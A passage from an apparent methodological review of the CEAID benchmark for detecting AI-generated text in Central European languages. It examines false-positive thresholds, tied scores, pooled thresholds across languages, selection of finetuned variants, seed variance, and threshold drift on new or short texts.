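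An FPR that averages 5% is good enough for ranking detectors, because the uncertainty is the same for all of them. A school that has promised its students a false-positive rate below 5% needs the stricter rule, which detects fewer AI texts. Under the bell-curve model, allowing 16 false positives in 500 human texts instead of 25 would lower Fast-DetectGPT's TPR from 31% to 24% and the finetuned Llama model's from 87% to 83%.

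Tong and colleagues' guarantee requires that the detector was not trained on the texts used to set the threshold, and that new human texts come from the same population as those texts.

### Thresholds read off the test set's own ROC curve

Like Dugan and colleagues, Macko and Kopal set each threshold using the test set's own human texts. They read the threshold off the ROC curve, so the FPR on those texts is 5% however unusual the sample is. If they had used separate human texts for calibration, the FPR measured on the test set would show how far the threshold missed the 5% target.

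This makes the reported TPRs slightly too high. By the counting argument, a threshold that flags 175 of 3,500 human texts has an average true FPR of 176/3,501, or 5.03%. A TPR reported "at 5%" therefore corresponds to a slightly higher FPR, which raises Fast-DetectGPT's TPR by about 0.1 points overall and by about 0.6 points in a single language, where the average true FPR is 5.2%. The increase is smaller for the finetuned detectors because their ROC curves are flatter near 5%, so it does not widen the gap between them and Fast-DetectGPT.

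Setting the threshold on the test set makes detectors look better than they would in use, mainly for a reason that sampling theory doesn't cover. The threshold is fitted to the test's particular mixture of newspapers and social networks, but a real user must apply it to whatever text arrives. On new kinds of text, the FPR can drift much further from 5% than these standard errors suggest.

### Ties and the zeros for Slovenian

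All of this assumes that no two texts have the same score. Ties at the top of the scale can leave a good detector with a TPR of 0.

Suppose a classifier gives its maximum score of 1 to 90 of 100 machine texts and to 6 of 100 human texts. Like ZeroGPT, it has no usable threshold at 5% FPR. Its TPR there is 0, although it would be 90% at an FPR of 6%. The AUC is barely affected because ties count as half. If each of the other ten machine texts outscores half of the 94 remaining human texts, the AUC is 0.92.

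CEAID's per-language results contain two such zeros, both for Slovenian. The Gemma-2-2B variant with the highest overall TPR catches 87% to 95% of machine texts in the other six languages but none in Slovenian. The pretrained BLOOMZ detector catches 15% to 24% in the other languages and none in Slovenian. Macko and Kopal do not explain the zeros. Tied scores are an inferred explanation, supported by other figures in their paper.

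One piece of evidence comes from the four detectors finetuned on German, Croatian, Hungarian and Polish. On Slovenian, the mDeBERTa variant has a TPR of 75.6%, but the average over all four detectors is 18.9%. That is exactly a quarter of 75.6%, so the other three must be at 0 or very close to it. However, the four AUCs average 0.929 with a standard deviation of 0.023, so none can be below about 0.89. Without ties, a detector with an AUC that high could have a TPR of 0 only if at least 5% of the human texts scored higher than every machine text.

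Another clue is that BLOOMZ's TPR is 12.5% on the smaller sample, which has 200 human texts in Slovenian instead of 500. If a group of human texts with the same score makes up slightly more than 5% of the full set, it could easily make up 5% or less of the sample, and the threshold would then become usable.

Trained classifiers are prone to such ties because their last step maps every score into the range from 0 to 1, and computers store a limited number of digits. In the usual 32-bit format, P rounds to exactly 1 once w·h + b exceeds about 17. In the 16-bit formats common for large models, this happens at about 6 or 8, depending on the format. If rounding is the cause, ranking texts by w·h + b itself breaks the ties and otherwise keeps the order the same.

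The problem also affects the detectors finetuned on Czech and Croatian. Their TPR over all seven languages averages 16.8% across the four base models, with a standard deviation of 33.5 points. These figures are possible only if one detector has a TPR of about 67% and the other three have almost 0, yet the four AUCs average 0.948. A table that lists only the best variant of each base model omits such failures.

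Statistical scores are not capped at 1 and seldom tie, but ties can occur. At a target FPR of 1%, two of Li and colleagues' detectors flagged no texts, human or machine, in one of the nine settings. These detectors average the rank, or the logarithm of the rank, that a language model gives each token among its predictions. The human texts were Wikipedia passages and the model was Qwen 2.5 32B. A possible explanation is that the model had memorised some passages so well that it ranked every token first, which would give all of those passages the best possible score. Li and colleagues do not give a reason, so this too is an inference.

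A detection rate of zero caused by rounding is weak evidence about whether a detector can tell human from machine text. It still matters to anyone who uses the detector as supplied, because no threshold on its output would keep the FPR at 5% and detect any machine text.

### One threshold for seven languages

The overall TPRs in CEAID use a pooled threshold, a single cut-off for all seven languages. Macko and Kopal also report a TPR for each language at its own threshold. Every language has the same number of test texts, so the average of these seven TPRs equals the detector's overall TPR with a separate threshold for each language, still at a 5% FPR.

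| Detector | Kind | TPR, pooled threshold | Average TPR, one threshold per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | finetuned | 89.5% | 89.7% |
| mDeBERTa-v3-base | finetuned | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | finetuned | 87.3% | 77.5% (90.4% without Slovenian) |
| XLM-RoBERTa-base | finetuned | 82.1% | 82.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | statistical | 40.9% | 43.3% |
| Binoculars | statistical | 38.7% | 44.3% |
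| LLM-Deviation | statistical | 18.1% | 32.3% |
| BLOOMZ-3B-mixed | pretrained | 15.4% | 16.3% (19.0% without Slovenian) |
| ChatGPT-detector-RoBERTa-Chinese | pretrained | 15.1% | 18.6% |
| Longformer | pretrained | 7.3% | 8.7% |

Separate thresholds barely change the finetuned detectors' results, apart from the zero for Gemma. All three statistical detectors improve, and LLM-Deviation's TPR nearly doubles. Binoculars overtakes Fast-DetectGPT, and the gap between the best finetuned and the best statistical detector narrows from 49 points to 45. Smaller calibration samples can account for only about half a point of these gains.

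An invented example shows how using one threshold for two languages can make a detector worse. Suppose human scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, centred at 0 in the first language and at 1 in the second. In each language, machine texts score 1.5 higher on average, with the same spread. Separate thresholds of 1.645 and 2.645 each flag 5% of human texts and catch 44% of machine texts. A pooled threshold must be 2.34 to flag 5% of human texts overall. It flags 1% of them in the first language and 9% in the second, so about 90% of the false positives are in the second language. The TPRs become 20% and 56%, and their average falls to 38%.

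Pooling would also lower the TPR of a stronger detector, from 91% to 85% if machine texts scored 3 higher instead of 1.5. The finetuned detectors don't have this loss because their scores for human texts are similar across languages, at least near the threshold. Their training may explain this, since it pushes the scores of human texts towards 0 whatever the topic or source. The effect seems to carry over between languages, since the Llama variant in the table was trained only on Polish.

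A statistical detector's scores don't share a common scale across languages because they depend on how well mGPT predicts each language. This varies with the amount of training data and how the model splits words into tokens. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars remove part of this difference by correcting for context, and they lose much less from pooling than LLM-Deviation does.

Pooling domains causes the same problem as pooling languages. Macko and Kopal don't report TPRs for single domains, but they report the AUC for each language within each domain. Averaging those 14 AUCs avoids both kinds of pooling.

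| Detector | AUC, all texts together | Average AUC within one language and domain |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Binoculars | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LLM-Deviation | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Within a single language and domain, the three statistical detectors perform equally well on average. Most of the differences among them in the overall results come from pooling languages and domains, because some detectors' scores are more comparable across these groups than others'. The finetuned detectors are still far ahead, with AUCs of at least 0.93 in both domains, so pooling explains only a small part of their lead.

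Training does not always put a detector's scores on a common scale across types of text. Zhou and colleagues' detector is a trained version of Fast-DetectGPT, and its scores for human texts still vary substantially among eight categories, including news, medicine and legislation. They therefore keep a separate set of human scores for each category and ask the user to choose one. If the user does not know the category, they use the largest of the eight p-values, which protects human writers from false positives but misses more machine texts.

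Separate thresholds are possible only when the group is known. A school usually knows an essay's language, but a platform that screens nine-word posts may have to guess, and Macko and Kopal found automatic language identification unreliable on short social-media texts. Which set of TPRs is the fairer comparison depends on the use, though the finetuned detectors have higher TPRs in both sets.

### Choosing between 5%, 1% and 0.1%

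Lower false-positive rates need many more human texts, because the threshold then depends on a few extreme scores. *IDEALENS* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a detector meant to recognise AI-generated ideas whoever wrote the words, sets a threshold only if the calibration set is expected to contain at least 25 false positives. A count of 25 has a standard error of about 5, so this rule limits the error in the false-positive rate to about a fifth of its value. The calibration set has 80,000 human texts, 10,000 in each of eight formats, which is enough for a target rate of about 0.03% overall or 0.25% within one format.

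| Target FPR | Human texts for 95% confidence that the FPR is no higher | Human texts for 25 expected false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 500 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 25,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 250,000 |

CEAID has 500 human test texts per language, the number this rule requires at a 5% threshold. All languages combined could also support a 1% threshold, but not a 0.1% threshold, where Macko and Kopal would expect only three or four false positives. NormDetect's 3,000 human documents are also too few for a 0.1% threshold. If three of them score above a threshold meant to give a 0.1% FPR, the true FPR could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.3%.

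The choice of false-positive rate can also change which detector looks best. Li and colleagues tested the same detectors at 5% and 1%. These are their results for news articles continued by Qwen 2.5 32B, before any of the edits they study.

| Detector | TPR at 5% target FPR | TPR at 1% target FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Log rank | 99.5% | 84.2% |
| Binoculars | 99.0% | 97.6% |
| Entropy gap | 97.1% | 95.3% |
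| Log-likelihood | 95.0% | 54.8% |

The entropy gap compares how improbable the tokens are with their expected improbability under the model's predictions. Both the entropy gap and Binoculars correct for context, and their performance hardly drops at the lower FPR. Log rank, which does not correct for context, falls from first place among these four to third. This is probably because some human articles are highly predictable throughout, which gives them extreme scores unless the detector corrects for it.

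Macko and Kopal report no TPRs at a 1% false-positive rate. The bell-curve model predicts about 68% for the finetuned Llama detector and 12% for Fast-DetectGPT, a gap as wide as the one it predicts at 5%. At 0.1% it predicts 38% and 3%. These are rough guesses, because the model already underestimates Fast-DetectGPT at 5% and real scores rarely follow a bell curve so far from the centre.

For anyone who acts on the results, the strongest reason to go below 5% is the number of false accusations. If a share π of the texts comes from machines, the share of flagged texts that people wrote is

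(1 − π) · FPR / [(1 − π) · FPR + π · TPR]

If 5% of 1,000 texts are machine-written, a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, about as good as CEAID's best, flags 45 of the 50 machine texts and about 47 of the 950 human ones. Just over half of the flagged texts are therefore human-written. With Fast-DetectGPT's TPR of 41% and the same FPR, that share rises to 70%.

The share of machine text can be higher than 5%. Zhou and colleagues cite estimates that at least 15.8% of reviews for a large machine-learning conference in 2024 were written with AI assistance. They also cite an estimate that at least 13.5% of that year's abstracts in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, were processed with language models. At those rates, about a quarter of the better detector's flags would be wrong if it recognised AI-assisted writing as well as it does fully generated text.

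If only 5% of texts are machine-written and the TPR stays at 90%, the FPR would have to be about 0.25% for no more than one in 20 flags to be wrong. By Rajendhran and colleagues' rule, setting a threshold for that FPR would require about 10,000 human texts, nearly three times as many as CEAID's test set contains.

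## Which finetuned variant to report

The finetuned detector with a TPR of 90% is the best of 124 variants, made by finetuning each of four base models on 31 combinations of training languages. In their comparison of the three kinds of detector, Macko and Kopal list only the variant of each base model with the best test results. They disclose this and also publish averages for all 31 combinations, so readers can redo the comparison with a different rule for choosing variants.

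### Unequal search effort

The finetuned detectors had many more chances to do well than the others.

| Kind | Detectors listed | Configurations tried | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuned | 4 | 124 | training languages and base model |
| Statistical | 3 | 3 | formula |
| Pretrained | 3 | 3 | choice of published detector |

Macko and Kopal also tuned the training settings by hand, though they tried only a few options. Finetuning and running the detectors took about 2,000 hours on an A100 GPU. The pretrained detectors also benefited somewhat from selection, because Macko and Kopal chose them partly for their results on the MultiSocial benchmark, though it tested only five pretrained detectors.

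A statistical detector can be run with different scoring models, the language models that supply its word probabilities, but it has no training languages to vary. Macko and Kopal used only mGPT. Ozaman (2026) studied detectors on Kazakh text in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* and computed 11 statistical scores with each of four families of language models. The table gives the TPRs at thresholds set for a 1% FPR.

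| Scoring model | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT | Best of the 11 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 50.3% | 10.8% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.6% | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| mGPT-1.3B | 0.9% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.3% | 1.5% | 7.8% |

With mGPT alone, the best statistical detector would have caught 10% of machine texts. Searching all four families raises that to 50%. Part of the increase may be specific to this benchmark, because Gemini models wrote much of the machine text and Gemma is built from the same technology. Gemma 4 is newer than CEAID, but Macko and Kopal could have tried the Llama and Gemma 2 models they were already finetuning.

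CEAID's 124 finetuned detectors have an average TPR of 71%. Under the bell-curve model, a better scoring model would have to raise Fast-DetectGPT's AUC from 0.79 to about 0.94 to match that. Ozaman's best statistical detector reached 0.93, but on longer texts. The median length was 175 words for human passages and 153 for machine ones, whereas half of CEAID's test texts are short social-media posts.

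Unequal effort can decide a close comparison. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, re-examined a comparison in which their own software for choosing and tuning models had beaten two established systems on 59% of 143 datasets. The software had chosen its models on the test data and had often run past its time limit. After they corrected both faults, it came first on only 34% of the datasets, and its lead over each rival was no longer significant. They attribute 4.8 points of the drop to choosing on the test data and most of the rest to unequal computing time. However, the original lead was tiny, with a median of 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on classification tasks, while CEAID's lead is 49 points.

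### The winner changes with the measure

For all four base models, the combination of training languages with the highest AUC differs from the one with the highest TPR at 5% FPR. The last column shows how each model's highest-TPR combination ranks among all 31 by average TPR over the four base models.

| Base model | Best by AUC | Best by TPR | Average rank of the TPR winner's languages |
|---|---|---|---|
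| Llama-3.2-3B | German, Hungarian, Polish | Polish | 18th |
| mDeBERTa-v3-base | Croatian, Czech, German, Polish | Croatian, German, Hungarian, Polish | 23rd |
| Gemma-2-2B | Czech, German, Polish | Croatian, German, Hungarian, Polish | 23rd |
| XLM-RoBERTa-base | all five | Czech, German | 3rd |

A combination of training languages that is best for one base model can be poor for another. Training on Croatian, German, Hungarian and Polish gave mDeBERTa and Gemma their highest TPRs, 87% each. But the average TPR for this combination across all four base models is 62.8%, with a standard deviation of 42.2 points, so the other two models' TPRs must be about 76% and 0%.

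The best variant also depends on the domain. mDeBERTa has its highest AUC on news when finetuned only on Czech, and its highest on social media when finetuned only on German. Choosing the best variant separately for each domain makes it easier to overfit the test data than choosing one for all domains, as *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) found for image classifiers. CEAID's main comparison reduces this risk by using one variant of each base model for all seven languages and both domains.

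Macko and Kopal found a significant difference between the best and worst combinations, yet they justify listing only the winners by saying that the worst "is not significantly lower". They compared all 465 pairs of combinations with a t-test, and about a third of the differences (about 155) were significant at the 5% level. If all combinations were equally good, about 23 would look significant by chance.

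The remark is more defensible if it means only that the differences in AUC are small. Average AUC falls by about 3 points, from 0.967 with all five languages to 0.933 with Croatian alone. But average TPR at 5% FPR falls from 84.9% with all five languages to 16.8% with Czech and Croatian.

### Variants that fail at the threshold

Three of the four detectors trained on Czech and Croatian detect almost no AI-generated text at the pooled threshold, probably because of the tied scores described earlier. With a separate threshold for each language, the four detect 60% of it on average.

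The averages and standard deviations of eight other combinations suggest similar failures. For example, three TPRs of 80% and one of 0% would have an average of 60% and a standard deviation of 40 points.

| TPRs near 0 among the four base models | Combinations | Average TPR | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 22 | 66% to 85% | 3 to 19 points |
| one | 6 | 56% to 63% | 38 to 42 points |
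| two | 2 | 35% and 39% | 40 and 45 points |
| three | 1 | 17% | 34 points |

This would mean that 13 of the 124 detectors caught almost no machine text at a pooled 5% threshold. The count is an inference, since Macko and Kopal give only average TPRs for most variants.

Failures occur in nine combinations that include Croatian and in none of the 15 that don't. Macko and Kopal do not discuss this pattern, but they find that training on Croatian transfers worst to Slovenian, so human-written Slovenian texts with top scores may be part of the reason. Leaving out Croatian would have avoided the failures, but nobody could have known that before seeing the results.

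### The gap under other reporting rules

The table shows how the finetuned result depends on which variants one reports.

| Finetuned result reported | AUC | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR lead over Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single variant | 0.976 | 90% | 49 points |
| Average of the four listed winners | 0.969 | 87% | 46 points |
| All five training languages, average of four base models | 0.967 | 85% | 44 points |
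| Median combination | 0.959 | 78% | 37 points |
| Average of all 124 variants | 0.957 | 71% | 30 points |
| Worst combination on each measure | 0.933 | 17% | −24 points |

The average of all 124 variants is the expected result of picking one at random. It is the closest match to the results for the statistical and pretrained detectors, which each had a single configuration. About one in ten variants fail, and the rest average 79%.

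The finetuned detectors stay well ahead under every rule except the one that reports the worst combination. About 110 of the 124 variants have a higher TPR than Fast-DetectGPT's 41%, and all of them have a higher AUC. In any set of four values, none can be more than 1.5 standard deviations below the average. Applying this limit to each combination shows that no variant has an overall AUC below about 0.89.

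Setting a separate threshold for each language gives a similar result. The average over all 124 variants rises to 74%, compared with 44% for the best statistical detector, which is now Binoculars. The lead is again 30 points, but it varies widely between languages.

| Test language | Average TPR of 124 finetuned variants | Highest TPR of a statistical detector |
|---|---|---|
| Czech | 92% | 47% |
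| Hungarian | 90% | 43% |
| Croatian | 84% | 51% |
| Slovak | 73% | 37% |
| Polish | 71% | 45% |
| German | 69% | 51% |
| Slovenian | 41% | 43% |

In Slovenian, the average finetuned variant does no better than a statistical detector. None of the variants was trained on Slovenian, and their results vary widely. The variants trained on Czech and German average 75%, while those trained on Czech, German and Croatian average 0.2%.

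### How much of the winners' lead is luck

The best of many measured scores tends to be too high, because picking the highest favors candidates whose scores were raised by chance. *BRIDGE* (2026), a study of updates to clinical prediction models, points out that the score of a single model chosen beforehand does not have this bias.

If 31 variants have the same true TPR, and their measured TPRs are independent and normally distributed around it with standard error σ, the highest measured TPR will exceed the true TPR by 2.06σ on average. For the best finetuned Llama model, σ is about 0.9 points, so this upward bias would be 1.9 points. For the best of all 124 variants, the bias would be about 2.6σ, or 2.3 points.

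The best statistical detector benefits from luck too. If Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars were equally good, the better of their two results would be too high by 0.56σ on average, or about 0.8 points, since their σ is about 1.5 points. On these assumptions, luck would add only about 1.5 points to the 49-point gap.

The actual bias is probably smaller, because all the variants face the same test texts. If the sample happens to contain many easy machine texts, every variant's TPR rises and the ranking stays the same. Only the texts on which variants disagree can produce a lucky winner. If the errors of any two variants have a correlation of ρ, the expected bias for the best of 31 becomes

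2.06σ √(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.8, this is 0.8 points instead of 1.9.

Zhang and Zhao measured this effect using software that compared about 40 candidate models on each dataset. A formula that treats the candidates' errors as independent predicted a bias of 1.30 points of accuracy, but the measured bias was 0.27 points. They attribute the difference to the shared test data, but part of it arises because their formula, σ√(2 ln K) for K candidates, is an upper bound. For 40 candidates it gives 2.72σ, while the exact value is 2.16σ. Using the exact value would lower the prediction to about 1.0 points, which is still almost four times the measured bias.

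In *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), choosing the best algorithm on test data raised the AUC by an average of 0.013 across 2,047 datasets. This bias did not grow detectably as the number of algorithms rose to 11, because the algorithms' errors were highly correlated. A bias of this size could change the ranking of CEAID's finetuned detectors, but it is much smaller than their lead of 0.19 over Fast-DetectGPT.

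Luck also matters less when the candidates differ in quality. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) shows mathematically that the selection bias becomes negligible when one candidate is clearly better, because that candidate wins whatever the sample. CEAID's variants do differ, and the four listed winners average 16 points more than all 124 variants. About 8 of those points come from leaving out the 13 failures, and about 8 from choosing the best of the working detectors. At most about 2 points can be due to luck in the sample of test texts, so most of the winners' advantage should reappear on new texts from the same sources.

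Selection can do more damage when data are scarce. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) tuned a classifier on 1,000 simulated datasets of 64 examples each. The cross-validation error they were minimising kept falling, but the true error began to rise after 30 to 40 steps because further adjustments fitted peculiarities of the sample. They found that such effects are often as large as the differences between learning algorithms. CEAID is much less exposed to this problem because it has 7,000 test texts, 31 fixed choices for each base model and a large gap between the kinds of detector.

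### One training run per variant

Two variants can differ in quality for reasons other than their training languages. Finetuning involves random choices, such as the starting weights of the classifier head and the order of the training texts, and a number called the seed determines them. Macko and Kopal report one detector for each base model and combination of languages. The Polish-trained Llama model may therefore rank first partly because of a good seed, and repeating the training could produce a different TPR.

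Other experiments show that seeds can matter a great deal. Ozaman trained mDeBERTa three times with the same recipe, calibrated it for a 1% FPR, and got TPRs from 89.3% to 99.8%. With a second recipe, which added transliterated text and look-alike letters to the training data, the TPR ranged from 32.4% to 99.7%. Ozaman explains that many machine texts and a few human ones score in a narrow band just below 1, where the threshold can land.

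The spread was even wider in David's (2026) Waterloo master's thesis, *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*. David trained a detector on text from eight OpenAI and Anthropic models, using three different seeds. At an FPR of 0.1%, the three resulting detectors caught 4.7%, 15.9% and 88.0% of GPT-3.5's texts. David attributes the instability to the small amount of training data, the short texts and a second training stage that concentrates on borderline cases.

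Both studies used stricter thresholds than CEAID, and the differences between seeds are probably smaller at 5%. David also reports the FPR at which each seed catches 90% of GPT-3.5's texts, which ranges from 0.10% to 1.12%. All three seeds would therefore catch at least 90% of these texts at an FPR of 5%. CEAID's failures show that finetuned detectors can still fail at a 5% threshold, though it is not known whether another seed would have avoided those failures.

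Averaging several runs makes the result more stable. Ozaman averaged the probabilities from three seeds, which gave TPRs of 98.8% for the first recipe and 99.7% for the second. CEAID's averages over four base models also smooth out some of the variation between seeds, so they show the effect of the training languages more reliably than any single top-scoring model does.

### Choosing a variant without the test results

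Researchers in domain generalisation, who train classifiers to work on data from unfamiliar sources, have faced the same problem. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose among its variants. They call selection on the test domain an "oracle" method and accept it only if researchers declare it, limit the number of tries and avoid comparing the results with baselines tuned differently. CEAID declares its choice of winners but compares them with detectors that were not selected this way.

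Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave each of nine algorithms the same budget of 20 random settings and repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits. Under these conditions, ordinary training did as well as or better than the methods designed for unfamiliar data. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that most of the specialised methods' gains on Colored MNIST, a set of artificially coloured digits, vanished without selection on the test data.

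The usual remedy is to choose the variant using validation data, which are labelled texts in neither the training set nor the test set. CEAID has enough texts for this, because each variant used only 3,944 of the 132,168 in the training split. Validation would expose a variant that catches nothing if the failure also occurs on the validation texts. The training split contains no social-media posts in Slovak or Slovenian, so validation texts drawn from it could miss failures on those posts. One of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's procedures suits this case better. It leaves out each training domain in turn, tests on the one left out and averages the results. Applied to languages, it would measure how well a training recipe transfers to a language absent from the training data, but it would require more training runs.

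Researchers who chose a variant after seeing the test results can still check that choice on other data. Ozaman admits choosing the study's final detector "with test results in view", and therefore evaluated it again on development texts it was not trained on. The TPR on text from the four training generators was 89.0% on the development texts and 85.2% on the test set, so selection does not seem to have inflated the test figure. However, the check used only 136 texts from those generators.

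Choosing the variant by a rule fixed in advance requires no validation data. An obvious default is to train on all available languages, which in CEAID gives an average TPR of 85%, 2 points below the listed winners, although any rule proposed now has the benefit of hindsight. For their tests on disguised text, Macko and Kopal trained all four base models on German, Hungarian and Polish. They chose this combination because it represented three branches of language families and had already done well. The resulting detectors caught 75% to 88% of the undisguised baseline texts, compared with 44% for Fast-DetectGPT.

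Publishing the result of every variant would help more than one kind of reader. A team that can train and validate many detectors needs to know how good the best ones are. A school that will train only one also needs to know how often training fails. The best TPR, the median TPR and the share of variants that beat the best statistical detector would cover both needs, and Macko and Kopal could report them without training more variants.

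It is harder to give different kinds of detector equal search budgets. Trying another scoring model requires no labelled texts, whereas each finetuned variant requires thousands, so the same number of tries does not mean the same effort. Cawley and Talbot recommend comparing each learning algorithm together with its selection procedure. Here, that would mean reporting the search, data and computing time used for each kind of detector. Ozaman's study, with 44 combinations of statistical score and scoring model, comes closer to a balanced search than CEAID. The best combination caught 50% of the machine text at a threshold set for a 1% FPR, while mDeBERTa, averaged over three seeds, caught 99% of the same text. That text came from the generators mDeBERTa was trained on.

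## Whether a 5% threshold stays at 5% on new text

Macko and Kopal fixed CEAID's false-positive rate at 5% on the test texts themselves, but a school or platform has to choose its threshold before the texts arrive. Even if the new texts come from the same sources, sampling error can move the actual rate by one or two percentage points. In experiments that applied a fixed threshold to other human texts, the rate changed much more, in some cases from 5% to 30%.

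### Default cut-offs and RAID's threshold search

In 2024, Dugan and colleagues measured the false-positive rates of eight open detectors on RAID's human texts at four cut-offs. *Who Writes What* reprints these rates, which include the ones quoted earlier for a cut-off of 0.5.

| Detector | Kind | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large (GPT-2) | pretrained | 6.14% | 2.91% | 1.46% | 0.25% |
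| RADAR | pretrained | 7.48% | 3.48% | 2.17% | 1.23% |
| RoBERTa-base (GPT-2) | pretrained | 8.71% | 6.59% | 5.18% | 3.38% |
| RoBERTa-base (ChatGPT) | pretrained | 21.6% | 15.8% | 15.1% | 10.4% |
| Binoculars | statistical | 0.07% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | statistical | 47.3% | 23.2% | 13.1% | 1.70% |
| GLTR | statistical | 100% | 99.3% | 21.0% | 0.05% |
| LLMDet | statistical | 97.9% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 75.3% |

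The pretrained classifiers, whose scores are probabilities, vary less. Even so, the classifier trained on ChatGPT's answers flags 10% of human texts when the threshold is a supposed 95% probability that a text is AI-generated.

Dugan and colleagues used a search to set a 5% threshold for every detector. According to *NormDetect*, the search starts at the average human score, moves up in steps and stops at the first threshold that meets the target. Because it moves in steps, it stopped at slightly different points for two scores that ranked every document in the same order, giving TPRs of 49.3% and 50.5%. The search guarantees the target rate only on RAID's human texts.

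### From one dataset to another

Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, set thresholds for eight statistical detectors using 2,000 human texts from GEN, an English dataset that includes scientific papers, Reddit posts and stories. They chose each threshold so that at most 5% of those texts scored above it, then applied the same thresholds to new human texts from GEN and two other datasets, HART and the English part of DetectRL-X.

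| Detector | FPR on new GEN texts | FPR on HART | FPR on DetectRL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 5.4% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| LRR | 4.5% | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| CPD | 3.8% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| Lastde++ | 3.5% | 3.8% | 22.7% |
| TempTest | 5.1% | 9.9% | 23.3% |
| NTS | 4.3% | 7.5% | 24.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 3.9% | 3.7% | 24.9% |
| Binoculars | 3.8% | 6.6% | 30.2% |

CPD, Tang and colleagues' own detector, measures how much the earlier text raises the probability of each token, compared with the rise expected under the language model. LRR, TempTest, NTS and Lastde++ use other statistics of the token probabilities.

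On new texts from GEN, the detectors' false-positive rates differ from 5% by about as much as sampling error would allow. On DetectRL-X, five of the eight detectors flag more than a fifth of human texts. Binoculars' rate rises from 5% to 30%. If its scores follow a bell curve, this means that human texts in DetectRL-X score about 1.1 standard deviations higher than those in GEN. That difference is about as large as the one between human and machine texts in CEAID, as implied by Fast-DetectGPT's AUC.

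The detectors that correct for context do badly at keeping their false-positive rate near 5% on new text, although the same correction made scores more comparable across languages in CEAID. Plain log-likelihood stays below 5% on DetectRL-X but catches only 7% of the machine texts there, so a stable false-positive rate doesn't by itself make a detector useful.

Tang and colleagues do not explain why DetectRL-X is so different. One of their experiments suggests that text length is partly responsible, at least for CPD, which sums a deviation for each token and then scales the total. When they divided the total by the number of tokens, the FPR on DetectRL-X was 11.9%. When they divided by the square root of the number of tokens, which keeps the spread of scores roughly constant as texts get longer, it was 6.5%. Very short texts can't be the whole explanation, because about 90% of the human texts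 in both GEN and DetectRL-X have at least 256 tokens.

They also applied CPD's English threshold to DetectRL-X texts in seven other languages. The FPR ranged from 4.6% in Chinese to 11.8% in Spanish. In German, the only one of these languages that CEAID also covers, it was 10.7%.

### Short texts

Text length can raise or lower the false-positive rate (FPR). In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) set thresholds at a 5% FPR on 200-token human passages from Wikipedia, news and Amazon reviews, then applied those thresholds to shorter passages.

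| Tokens | Binoculars, measured FPR | Binoculars, predicted FPR | Log-likelihood, measured FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.8% | 5% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 12% | 3.4% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 21% | 3.5% |
| 30 | 21.9% | 26% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 24.0% | 30% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 29.4% | 36% | 1.0% |

The predictions come from a simple formula. A score that averages over n tokens varies more from text to text when n is small, and its standard deviation is proportional to 1/√n. If the average human score stays the same at every length, a threshold set at 200 tokens gives

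FPR at n tokens = 1 − Φ(1.645 √(n / 200))

At 10 tokens, the standard deviation is about 4.5 times its value at 200 tokens. The threshold is then only 0.37 standard deviations above the human average, and 36% of human texts score above it. Binoculars roughly follows this formula because its average human score is 0.899 at every length.

Log-likelihood behaves differently because its average changes with text length. The first words of a passage are hard to predict because the model has little context, and they make up most of a short passage. The average human score falls from −3.46 at 200 tokens to −5.48 at 10, while the standard deviation rises from 0.42 to 1.37. The threshold set on 200-token texts is −3.46 + 1.645 × 0.42 = −2.77, which is two standard deviations above the 10-token average. The formula therefore predicts an FPR of a little over 2%, and the measured rate is 1%. At this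 threshold, the detector also misses nearly all short machine texts.

Using a separate threshold for each text length kept the average false-positive rate between 4.9% and 5.0% for every detector and length over 300 random splits of the data, though an individual split could be off by about 1.7 points. With one threshold for all lengths from 10 to 100 tokens, Binoculars flagged 10.6% of the shortest human passages and 1.4% of the longest.

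Even at the same text length, a threshold's false-positive rate can differ from 5% between sources. At 50 tokens, the log-likelihood threshold set on all three sources together flagged 13.2% of the Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of the news passages.

CEAID applies the same threshold to social-media posts, which average nine words, and news articles, which average 115. If Binoculars followed the formula on these texts, its scores would vary 3.6 times as much on posts as on articles. A threshold that flags 5% of all the human texts would then flag 10% of the posts and almost none of the articles, so nearly all of the 175 false positives would be posts. This estimate is rough because Macko and Kopal ran Binoculars with a different language model and do not report false positives separately for posts and articles.

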